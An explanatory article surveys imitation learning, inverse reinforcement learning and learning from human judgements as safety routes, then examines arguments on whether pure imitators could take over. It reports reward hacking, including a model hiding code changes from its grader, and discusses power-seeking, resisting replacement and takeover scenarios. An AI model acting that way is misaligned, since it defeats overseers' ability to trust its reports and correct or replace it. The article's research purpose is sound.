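# Imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and ease of evaluation as routes to safer AI training

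## Demonstrations, inferred goals and judgements as sources of training signal

Imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human judgement are methods for training a machine on a task that nobody can fully describe in advance. Their training signals are, respectively, what people do, the goals their behaviour suggests, and their opinions of the machine's work. AI safety researchers became interested in these methods because the obvious alternative, writing down a numerical target for the machine to maximise, goes wrong in ways that could become dangerous as machines grow more capable.

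Suppose a company wants a program to answer letters about disputed invoices, late parcels and refunds, and has an archive of replies written by its clerks. It could train the program to write what a clerk would have written. It could infer from the archive what the clerks were trying to achieve, such as satisfying the customer within the refund rules, and train the program to achieve that. Or it could let the program write its own replies and have a supervisor approve or reject them. With the first method, the program would learn the clerks' habitual mistakes. The second might discount those mistakes as slips. With the third, a mistake would survive only if the supervisor overlooked it.

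### Policies, rewards and reinforcement learning

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, given what it has seen. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability that the policy π gives to action a in situation s. For the letter program, s is the customer's letter together with the words of the reply so far, and a is the next word. A language model is a policy in this sense because it assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Calling a system a policy does not imply that it has plans or intentions.

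A reward is a number, r(s, a), that scores an action a in a situation s. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions more likely when they lead to a higher reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. The thermostat can turn the heater on or off, and it earns one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. At first it switches the heater at random and the temperature swings. Nobody shows it what to do, but over many rounds of trial and error, the choices that earned points become more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm.

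The goal in RL is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Lambert explains that the standard set-up for language models is simpler because it treats a whole reply as one action with one score at the end, so there are no later rewards to discount. The reward for a reply y to a letter x is r(x, y).

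RL in this basic form asks very little of people. Somebody has to supply the reward, and the machine finds the behaviour.

### What a written reward gets wrong

The company might award one point for every letter that brings no further complaint within a month. A program that maximises this could grant every refund in full. The score would correctly reflect that customers are content, but the formula leaves out the cost of the refunds, which any manager would have mentioned if asked. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research agenda from 2018, traces the difficulty to the fact that users have only an implicit understanding of their own objective. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues argued that a machine should treat the written reward as evidence about what its designer wants and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had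 in mind, because a reward written for one kind of terrain may be a bad guide on another.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the system obtains a high score without doing what its designers meant the score to measure. The letter program might add a line warning customers that any further correspondence will delay their refund, which would reduce both complaints and customer satisfaction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Steinhardt, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) groups reward hacking with harmful side effects because both come from having the wrong objective. It lists separately the case in which the objective is right but too expensive to evaluate often, as can happen when a company has to pay a supervisor to read letters.

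Reward hacking happens in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that, during some training exercises, its model Claude hid code changes from the automated system grading its work so that the work would pass.

A further worry, based more on argument than on observation, is that a system may seek money, computing power, access to other systems and freedom from being switched off, because these tend to help whatever its goal is. A program that can only write letters has little use for any of them. But if the program controls the company's records and its score depends on the number of complaints, it could raise the score by gaining control of the complaints log or by stopping the manager from replacing it. This incentive can exist even if nobody rewards control for its own sake. The argument depends on two premises that people dispute. The first is that the system plans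 far enough ahead, over a wide enough range of actions, for such means to be useful. The second is that training on a score produces something that pursues a goal, rather than a collection of habits that happened to score well.

### Copying what people do

Imitation learning trains a system to act as a demonstrator, human or otherwise, would act in the same situation. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary prediction. The company takes pairs of situation and action, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, from the archive and adjusts the policy π to maximise the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ). The program learns to give a high probability to each word the clerk wrote, given the letter and the words before it. The method requires people who can already do the job and a record of them doing it.

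Imitation is appealing for safety because the program cannot raise its score by frightening customers or editing the complaints log. The score measures how well the program predicts the archive, which is fixed, so nothing the program writes to a customer can change it. Clerks also do not usually try to seize control of the company's records, so a faithful copy of a clerk should not try either. The textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the avoidance of such loopholes as the reason to favour imitation over direct RL. The argument depends on the copy being faithful, however, and a small error can take the copy into a situation that no clerk ever faced, where further errors are more likely.

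Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that imitation learning is a dominant way of training machines, and that people fail to notice because they don't use the word. Object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, translation systems copy translators, and transcription systems copy transcribers. He granted that this may not be the most useful way for an engineer to think about such systems, but he saw no difference between them and other imitation learners from the point of view of control. He did not expect them to become dangerous when scaled up; the difficulty he saw was that they might stop working and be replaced by something else. His main exceptions were RL and game-playing programs. Ten years on, the RL exception is much larger, because developers now apply RL to the same language models that began by copying text.

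### Inferring what people were after

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same demonstrations as behavioural cloning, but it produces a reward that the demonstrator appears to pursue, rather than a policy. In the letter program, the company would look for an r that makes the clerks' replies sensible choices. It could then use RL or a planning method to find replies that score well under that r.

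CeSIA's textbook counts IRL as a kind of imitation learning, as do many authors. The narrower usage, which separates the two, is more helpful for questions of safety because copying behaviour and pursuing an inferred goal lead to different results in new situations. If a letter arrives about a product the company has just started to sell, the archive contains no reply to copy, but the goal "satisfy the customer within the refund rules" still applies. An inferred goal might also lead to better letters than the clerks ever wrote, if the clerks were overworked.

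Like imitation learning, inverse reinforcement learning needs demonstrations from people, but it also relies on an easily missed assumption about how closely people's behaviour follows their goals. If clerks write short replies late in the afternoon, they may value brevity, or they may want to go home. We can't tell which from the letters alone. If the inferred reward is wrong, a system that optimises it will have all the problems of one trained on a hand-written reward.

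### Learning from a judge

A judge is the person, model or program that scores a system's output. The supervisor could give each reply a mark, but most developers ask for comparisons. The program writes two replies to the same letter, the supervisor picks the better one, and the process repeats thousands of times. A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict the supervisor's choices. A standard form for this, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that the supervisor prefers reply y₁ to reply y₂ at

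1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

If the rewards for two replies differ by one point, the supervisor is expected to choose the higher-scoring reply about 73% of the time. If they differ by two points, the figure is about 88%. Only the gap affects these probabilities, so the reward has no natural zero. RL then adjusts the letter program to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

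To train a program through judgements, a supervisor must be able to tell a better reply from a worse one, but need not be able to write either. This is easier than providing demonstrations to imitate, and it is the main reason why learning from judgements might let a machine outperform its teachers. Judgements also help with omissions, because a supervisor who sees the program refunding everybody will object even if nobody thought to put refunds into a formula beforehand.

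Comparisons lose information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, notes that they may hide the intensity of a preference. A supervisor who slightly prefers one reply records the same choice as a supervisor who finds the other reply appalling. The choices also reflect the particular people who make them. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limits of early work on RLHF, and almost entirely English data among the limits of the example answers used with it. The reward model estimates those people's judgement from a finite sample, and Lambert calls it a proxy at best. Reward hacking can therefore return if the system being trained learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

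### How a current language model combines these methods

Developers rarely use only one of these sources of training signal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the usual sequence, which starts with pre-training. This produces a base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Pre-training is behavioural cloning on a very large scale, with the people who put text on the internet as the demonstrators. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. When Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders, a treaty on plant varieties and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the later stages of training, answered in two sentences.

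Those later stages are together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation on a much smaller set of chosen example answers, so that the model responds to a letter of complaint with a reply instead of another complaint. RL then trains the model against a reward learned from comparisons. The comparisons may come from people or from another language model. Using a model is cheaper, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that it may pass on the judging model's biases.

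The newest addition is RL in which an automatic check, such as a test suite, does the scoring. Lambert gives simple examples in *Lecture 5* of the course that accompanies his book. If a model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, a program can compare its answer with 77. If it is asked for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, a program can run the function and check that the tenth is 55. But if it is asked to explain opportunity cost, somebody has to judge whether the explanation is clear. The letter program would need both kinds of scoring, since a check could confirm the invoice number and the arithmetic of a refund, but a reader would still have to judge the tone. In *What Broke & Why*, a book on failed training runs, Verma (2026) sums up the division of labour by saying that fine-tuning teaches form, preferences teach taste, and automatic checks teach judgement. Real recipes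 rarely separate these so cleanly, as Lambert acknowledges.

Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI documented in full, was trained on about a million example answers, about a million pairs of answers with a preference between them, and about 10,000 problems with automatic checks. DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, mixed the methods more thoroughly. According to Lambert, the developers fine-tuned a base model on more than 100,000 worked examples of reasoning, then ran RL with automatic checks until the gains levelled off. They selected good outputs from that model, built a set of roughly 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned on those, using imitation to pass on behaviour learned through RL. They finished with RL on both automatic checks and learned preferences.

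Demonstrations often come from another model rather than a person. Most of Tülu 3's example answers came from other language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this practice, called distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher model, and reports that some researchers have obtained highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. Any safety advantage of imitating people does not necessarily carry over to imitating a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

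The leading companies disclose much less. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 5.5, from October 2026, was pre-trained on large and diverse datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training". Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data for RL as part of more than 10 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) of text. OpenAI, in its system card for GPT-5.5, mentions data from human trainers and says that its reasoning models learn to reason through RL. Neither company says in these documents how much of the training was RL. The figures for R1 are public. Its RL took about 147,000 hours of processor time, roughly 5% of the 2.8 million hours used for pre-training. Lambert expects the share of post-training to keep rising. If he is right, less and less of a typical model's behaviour will come from copying people.

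Whether any of these methods makes AI safer depends on three questions. Is a copy of a person safe, and is it still useful once the company wants better letters than its clerks can write? Can anyone infer a person's goals from their behaviour, when the clerks were tired, bound by rules and sometimes mistaken? And can people judge work that they could not have produced? Developers already face the last question. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that human evaluation costs more as a model's chains of reasoning get longer, and that on tasks near or above expert level the evaluators may need a model's help to find the errors. A supervisor can quickly check a one-page reply to a customer, but would find it harder to check a forty-page answer to a regulator, full of calculations that nobody at the company could have done.

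## How a system learns from demonstrations and how its errors grow

Training makes the letter program behave much like a clerk, but not exactly. The remaining differences matter more than they would in an ordinary prediction task, because the program's actions determine what it has to deal with next.

### Behavioural cloning step by step

The company first records n demonstrations, each a sequence of T situations and actions. For a letter, T is the number of words. It then chooses a family of policies, such as all possible settings of a particular neural network, and searches that family for the policy with the lowest log loss:

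L(π) = Σᵢ Σₜ log(1 / π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)),

where sᵢₜ and aᵢₜ are the situation and the action at step t of demonstration i. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the probability of the recorded actions. A word to which the program gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a word to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident mistakes are expensive. Finally, the company tests the policy on demonstrations that it held back from training.

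The final test can be misleading because the held-back letters contain only situations that clerks created. When the program writes its own letter, each word becomes part of the situation for the next one. Suppose it opens by promising a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one. No clerk would have started that way, so the archive has no example of how to continue, and the second sentence is likely to be worse than the first.

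Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) describe this problem in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They recorded a person steering a kart around a track floating in space in the racing game Super Tux Kart, then trained a simple controller on the images and joystick positions. The kart kept falling off the track, and more laps of demonstration did not help. The laps were nearly all alike, and a driver who stays on the track never shows how to get back from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., their cloned controller often left Mario stuck against an obstacle because the demonstrator, a planning program, always jumped from further back.

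### How much a small error can cost

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse a cloned policy can do than the demonstrator. Let ε be the policy's average error rate per step in the situations the demonstrator meets, and suppose the penalty at each step is at most 1. Over T steps, the policy's expected total penalty exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 100² × 0.001 = 10. If errors did not compound, the extra penalty would be Tε = 0.1, a hundred times less.

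The difference comes from errors that the policy cannot recover from. One error per thousand steps averages 0.1 errors per 100-step run. If all the errors fall on the first step, one run in ten starts with a wrong move. If that move ruins the whole run, the policy loses 100 points one time in ten, or 10 on average. This example shows that the bound is tight, meaning that no smaller bound holds for every task. On many tasks, errors do less damage. The bound also rises quickly with length, to 40 points for 200 steps. At 1,000 steps it equals the most points a run can lose, so it rules out nothing.

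### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation") to supply the missing examples. They train a policy on ordinary demonstrations, let it act, and record the situations it reaches. The demonstrator then labels each one with the action they would have taken. The researchers add these labelled situations to the earlier data, train a new policy on all of it, and repeat the cycle. For the letter program, a clerk would read its half-written replies, including those that had begun badly, and supply the next words.

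How well this works depends on how easily the demonstrator could recover from a mistake. A clerk can repair a clumsy sentence in the next one, but can't unsend a letter that revealed a customer's bank details. Let u be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy has an error rate of ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. The proof replaces the demonstrator with the learner one step at a time, and each of the T replacements adds at most uε. In the 100-step example, u = 2 gives a ceiling of 0.2. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the ceiling is back at 10. The ceiling therefore grows linearly with the length of the task only if u stays fixed.

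In the kart game, Ross and colleagues trained a controller with DAgger, using about one lap of data per round. After 15 rounds, the controller never fell off the track. A controller trained with an earlier interactive method still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

Training with an interactive expert takes up the demonstrator's time and requires letting a half-trained system act. In *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025) point out that such access to an expert is often too expensive or impossible for safety-critical systems. They see the lack of guarantees against this kind of drift as a central barrier to certifying autonomous systems trained by imitation. Imitation learners that ask for help during use also need a person on call.

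### When length does not matter

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound made plain behavioural cloning look like a poor choice for long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it can do much better. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same situation, they proved that a policy trained with log loss falls short of the demonstrator's expected reward by at most

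8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n,

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the family, n is the number of demonstrations, and R is the largest possible total reward for a run. The number of steps, T, does not appear. With R = 1, a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 0.14, whether a run lasts 50 steps or 5,000.

The result needs three conditions besides the log loss:

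- The family contains the demonstrator's own policy.
- The total reward stays within a fixed range however long the task is. A letter might earn one point for being right, for example, instead of a point for every word.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that a longer task does not automatically mean more to learn.

This is compatible with the quadratic bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues considered the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. The two behave identically until the first departure, so this chance is the same whichever of them is in control. Log loss suits this way of counting because the log-probabilities of the steps add up to the log-probability of the whole run. In the 100-step example, the chance of a departure was 0.1, so the loss is at most 0.1 points if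 the whole run is worth one point, and at most 10 points if every step is worth one. Foster and colleagues found that, for a given number of demonstrations, the chance of a departure need not rise with T. With a point per step, the loss then grows linearly instead of quadratically. Under the same conditions, no interactive method does better across all families of policies, although one may help on particular tasks.

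Clerks don't always word the same reply the same way, and this variation means a system needs more demonstrations to copy them. When a demonstrator acts partly at random, the guaranteed limit on the system's shortfall shrinks with 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Halving that limit therefore takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If every step carries its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², where T is the number of steps.

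Foster and colleagues also tested the prediction by varying the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider. The shortfall did not grow significantly in either. A small language model that had to close brackets in the right order did get worse as the strings grew longer, which they attribute to the demonstrator's policy becoming more complicated with length. These experiments guaranteed the first condition by using a neural network as the demonstrator and giving the imitator the same architecture, but nobody can guarantee it for a human demonstrator.

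Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied what happens when that condition fails. Errors can then grow with length again, even if the family contains a policy very close to the demonstrator's. They proved that this happens in the worst case for every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step. A different statistical method avoids this growth but takes an impractical amount of computation.

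Continuous actions, such as steering angles, are also hard to imitate because an imitator can't match the demonstrator's angle exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks in which the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the controlled system would settle down on its own. In their simulation, applying no control at all ended up better than every learned policy. Having the imitator commit to several actions at a time reduced the problem, and they proved that sufficiently varied demonstrations can prevent it. These tasks are worst cases. The walking figure that Foster and colleagues used also has continuous actions, but its errors did not grow this way.

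### Copying the wrong cue

A cloned policy can also predict the demonstrator very well for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from pictures of the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can achieve a low loss on the recordings by braking when the light is on and ignoring the pedestrian in the road. When the network is driving, the light stays off until the network itself brakes, so the car doesn't stop. A second network, trained without the dashboard in its images, has to rely on the road and drives well.

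Extra information therefore makes the driving worse, and a test on held-back recordings cannot reveal this, because the light predicts braking there too. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation in which some networks also received the car's recent path. These networks predicted the held-back demonstrations better than the others did, but they covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and averaged more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied widely between runs, so the gap in distance is stronger evidence.

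In more recordings of the same kind, the light would predict braking just as well. Someone has to break this correlation, for instance by switching the light on and off and watching whether the driver brakes. De Haan and colleagues did the equivalent by training policies that relied on different sets of cues, then comparing them by asking the expert questions or measuring the rewards they earned in use. *GABRIL* (2025) used records of where people look to steer a cloned policy towards the relevant parts of an image.

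### Language models that read their own words

Because pre-training is a form of behavioural cloning, language models face the same problem. They learn from text that people wrote, but as they generate text they rely more and more on their own output, so an early mistake becomes part of what they have to continue. Some mistakes are harmless, such as a misspelled word that doesn't affect later predictions. A wrong refund in the first line of a letter is more serious, because every later sentence has to agree with it or contradict it.

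Ross and colleagues measured a small version of this effect in handwriting recognition. A program that read each letter of a word separately got 82% of letters right. Giving it the previous letter as well raised this to 83.6%, although it had trained with correct previous letters and had to use its own guesses when tested. Training it on its own guesses with DAgger raised accuracy to 85.5%.

The horizon-free result gives some reason to expect that large language models can avoid the worst compounding of errors, since they train with log loss and share their parameters across steps. But the result's first condition, that the model can represent the demonstrator's behavior, is doubtful. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples where it is likely to fail: a model too small to represent all the text on the internet, and a weak student that learns from a powerful teacher.

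On-policy distillation applies the idea behind DAgger to a student and a teacher that are both language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) presents it as learning from self-generated mistakes. The student writes its own reply instead of copying one of the teacher's. The teacher then gives its probabilities for the next word at each point in that reply, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. A teacher model can do this for millions of words, which a human teacher could not.

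Theory partly supports this method. Foster and colleagues argue that a student able to represent its teacher exactly would gain no general advantage from it on long texts. A weaker student might gain more. In a two-step task they constructed, the demonstrator's first action is very hard to copy but any mistake is easy to repair, and an interactive learner succeeds by concentrating on the repair. But Rohatgi and colleagues' lower bound also covers the step-by-step objectives of interactive methods, so a teacher's corrections can't always stop errors from growing with length.

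Researchers are still working out when on-policy distillation is worth using. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) examines where it helps and where it hurts, and *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) examines training in which the student does not learn. The method also slightly changes the safety argument for imitation, because the student's own writing, rather than a fixed archive, now determines which situations it trains on.

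### When an exact copy is impossible

All these methods try to make the system imitate the demonstrator more closely. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano considered what "close" should mean when a machine cannot do what the person does. He thought human limits at a task were manageable, because an AI could help the demonstrator. He was more worried that people and machines have different abilities, so most realistic systems will be unable to match a person exactly in any rich task.

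His example is a robot that learns to stack blocks from a person who succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs ten seconds. It can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time, because that matches what the person does in 5% of trials, while stacking slowly never does.

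KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, gives the same answer. For a robot with behaviour P and a person with behaviour Q, it is the sum of P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)) over all outcomes x. A robot that always fails scores log(1/0.05), or about 3. A robot that sometimes stacks slowly scores infinity, because the person never does that. Log loss also favours failure, because the robot can't produce the fast successes and can only raise the probability of the recorded failures.

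The letter program could face the same difficulty if the clerks could look up a customer's account and it could not. It might send everybody the apology that clerks send when they can't find a record, or invent a plausible figure where the clerks wrote the true balance. Both replies resemble letters in the archive, but the invented figure could do real harm. The most useful reply might be to ask the customer for a statement, which no clerk ever needed to do.

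Christiano concluded that imitation training does not guarantee that a system will do only what its user would do, and that such a guarantee would be undesirable anyway, because the right behaviour for the robot is something the person never does. The system's behaviour depends on how it approximates a target it can't reach. He saw returning to maximisation as the most obvious remedy, either by inferring the person's goal and pursuing it or by having a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He called this sensible but still thought direct imitation was worth trying to repair, because maximisation brings back some of the problems that imitation might avoid.

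## The argument that an AI trained only to imitate people would be safe

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) accept that imitators make mistakes, but argue that an advanced one would be very unlikely to make a mistake that causes human extinction. A simpler case is a robot that knocks the blocks over every time, which copies a person badly but isn't dangerous.

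### The premises and their scope

Cohen and Hutter consider an AI system that gains total control over humanity, leaving everyone defenceless, and then causes or allows extinction. Their argument has four premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. Very few people who did gain it would accept human extinction.
3. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person, and easy to tell apart from one.
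4. An advanced imitator imitates people well.

So an advanced imitator would probably not do this. Cohen and Hutter also argue that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should be able to defend every step of the story, because training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a person, which is a safe target.

The conclusion is only about extinction. An imitator that wrote a million fraudulent emails a day would not be a counterexample, since people write fraudulent emails too. The conclusion also covers only systems trained by imitation alone. Cohen and Hutter contrast these with RL agents that plan over long periods, which developers train to be as competent, rather than as human-like, as possible. They want regulators to restrict such agents without burdening imitators. Few leading products would benefit from exempting imitators, because all current cutting-edge language models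 are RL agents that training keeps close to a purely predictive base model, according to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025).

### Whether people refrain or merely can't

The first premise is true, but the reason could be that people are unwilling to take control of humanity or that they are unable to. Matthew Barnett argued for the second explanation in the discussion under a forum post by Grilo (2024), which introduced a preprint of the paper and has the same title, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. He added that we have no data on what people would do if they could take control. He would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten would take $10 trillion without broad consent, given the chance to get it and spend it.

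Grilo replied that most people lose interest in taking risks for more money long before that point, that people usually gain power gradually, and that a good copy would do the same. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe, but mainly because he doubted that imitation would make them overwhelmingly powerful. He thought their lack of power was a poor thing to rely on in the long run, because almost any AI is safe if it is weak enough.

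If Barnett is right, the argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is stronger, since even a tyrant usually wants his family, his friends and some admirers to stay alive. But there are exceptions. In the same discussion, Geoffrey Miller pointed to religious and political extremists who want mass death, and asked what would happen if somebody trained an imitator on them. Grilo answered that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so extremists would have only models far behind the best. This addresses imitators built by extremists, but a model trained on the whole internet is also trained on what extremists write, and can continue their text if a user supplies the beginning.

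### How much a low error rate proves

The fourth premise is that the imitator imitates well, and log loss is the usual measure of this. If P is the probability distribution of the person's behaviour and Q is the imitator's, the imitator's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by KL(P‖Q) on average. This is the KL divergence with the person's probabilities first this time.

Suppose the imitator matches the person exactly, except that with probability δ it does something no person would do. Then Q(x) = (1 − δ)P(x) for everything the person does, and the extra loss is log(1/(1 − δ)), which is about δ. If δ is one in a million, the extra loss is about 0.000001 per run, and no realistic test on held-out data would detect it. Over a hundred million runs, the imitator would do something no person would do about a hundred times.

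Most of these departures would be gibberish. Taking control of humanity would require a long series of well-chosen actions, which random slips will not produce. For rare slips to lead to a catastrophe, something inside the imitator would have to organise them, and most of the objections that Cohen and Hutter answer are proposals for what that might be.

### A component that pursues a goal

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) argued that a machine that only answers questions, which people often suggest as a safe alternative to one that acts, still "needs goals in order to decide how to think". It has to choose what to look into, which methods to use, and which of countless possible answers to give. He thought we overlook this because telling somebody that it is half past seven doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

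Cohen and Hutter suggest that an AI trained to imitate a person might need a component that directs its attention in order to predict that person very well. The component's goal would be accurate prediction. Since most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, the component might try to gain that control.

They call this component a subagent, and its "beliefs" are whatever internal model it uses to compare its options. They compare two models. In the first, the subagent's choices affect only the rest of the computation, until the prediction comes out. In the second, its choices also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Both models fit everything that has happened so far, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no effect outside the machine until it finishes. The first model is simpler, so the subagent should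 end up with it and have no reason to try to affect anything outside the computation.

An obvious reply is that a system needs a detailed picture of the Earth to predict people, and the Earth includes the computer. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a picture contains only what the subagent actually does. To choose between options, the subagent must also represent what would happen if it took actions it never takes, and connecting those outcomes to the picture adds complexity. Their answer is fairly convincing for a component that learns only from its own record of good and bad predictions. The extra complexity might be small if the component could draw on the imitator's general knowledge of computers, but nobody in this debate has measured it.

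In 2023, Yudkowsky made a similar but more direct argument that if a system can simulate a person working out how to achieve something, it must contain that ability somewhere. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement of the objection, this ability would then identify controlling people as the best means to its ends. They reply that people plan rather lazily, so an imitator only needs to plan lazily. They also point out that a planning routine only produces a plan. If it works out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured, no computers are made until somebody sends the emails.

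Developers now connect language models to email accounts, so some systems send emails. But a system trained only to imitate people sends what it predicts a person would send, so its plans are about as dangerous as those of the people it copies.

### A story about a dangerous machine

In a 2022 short story, Branwen objected that an imitator of human text might take its own recent output to be the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It would then continue the story as such stories usually go, with the AI taking over. This could happen without any hidden component. Cohen and Hutter note that Branwen considered this plausible enough to discuss rather than likely.

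They doubt that it would happen by accident, since "people on Earth wrote this" is true and explains the training text better. Someone could set it up deliberately, as the makers of ChaosGPT did. Even so, a human author doesn't know how to take over the world. The author can write that the machine seized the power grid, but can't give instructions that would work, and neither can an imitation of the author.

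This is a good answer to the worry about extinction, but it doesn't rule out smaller disasters. An ordinary novelist could easily write a villain who deletes a company's records or blackmails its manager, and a system with access to those records could do the same.

### A predictor that suspects its own data

Christiano's 2016 objection concerns an idealised predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data. The predictor uses the Solomonoff prior, which Xu (2020) describes in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Under this prior, each additional bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the objection to a case close to imitation, in which people use the predictor to find out what somebody in a sealed room will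 write after thinking for a year.

Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might guess that somebody elsewhere is using such a predictor, and arrange for their universe to output exactly the data the predictor has seen so far. The predictor would then treat their universe as a plausible explanation of the data. At a time they chose, the beings could switch the output to something else, such as instructions for building an AI that serves their interests. Christiano thought this was possible, but not necessarily probable, for the advanced systems that people will actually build.

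Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings are unnecessary to the explanation. To match our data, the beings would have to pick our world out of all the worlds worth manipulating. A program that picks a world from the same range without simulating any beings produces the same data and should be shorter. Besides, if the version with the beings were simpler, we ought to believe it about our own lives.

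Wyeth (2025) writes in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* that he used to find that last point persuasive. He came to think that the predictor's position differs from ours, because we know that we are part of the world we observe. The idealised predictor doesn't assume that it is running on a computer anywhere, so it has no reason to expect its data to come from a robot's sensors rather than, for example, the inside of a star. Beings who deliberately target decision-makers would explain why the data comes from those sensors. Wyeth still listed many obstacles. The beings would have to evolve fairly early in a simple universe, have enormous computing power, and care a great deal about universes they can never visit. He guessed that the problem doesn't arise in practice.

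Another difficulty, raised in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so the beings could not use it or simulate anyone who does. Real imitators are neural networks that training adjusts a little at a time. They don't weigh all possible programs either, and it is unclear how much of Christiano's objection applies to them.

### Learning to plan without learning the limits

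Krueger's objection in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) fits neural networks better. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model biased toward simple explanations should learn something that approximates their planning when it learns to imitate those decisions. It probably won't get the planning exactly right. A person might look only a certain distance ahead, or care about an outcome only up to a point, and the model might learn to plan without those limits. Such a planner could well seek resources and control.

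Krueger was unsure how much this mattered. He conceded that small errors in the imitation may be harmless, and that designers could choose models that cannot represent such planners.

Cohen and Hutter restate the objection as the claim that "achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". They answer that the model has to fit all of its data. People who spend hours wording a paper are trying hard, but they don't act like a planner that would first take over the world as a precaution. Even if a few of the recorded actions were optimal, a model that planned perfectly in those cases and like a person in all others would be more complicated than one that planned like a person throughout.

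Evidence can quickly overcome a preference for simplicity. Suppose a planner without limits takes 20 fewer bits to describe than one with human limits, which gives it prior odds of about a million to one. Suppose also that, where the limits matter, the clerk's actual choice has a probability of 0.9 under the limited planner and 0.1 under the unlimited one. Each record of such a choice then shifts the odds by a factor of nine toward the limited planner, so seven records are enough to cancel the unlimited planner's initial advantage.

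The reply therefore works if the archive contains such situations. It contains plenty for a planner far more skilled than any clerk, because that planner would keep noticing chances to gain influence that the clerks missed. A planner with an ordinary clerk's abilities and a far-reaching private goal is harder to rule out, because it would answer the letters like everybody else if it had no real chance of gaining power. Barnett's distinction between being unwilling and being unable matters here too. However, one planner of ordinary ability is not much of a threat to humanity.

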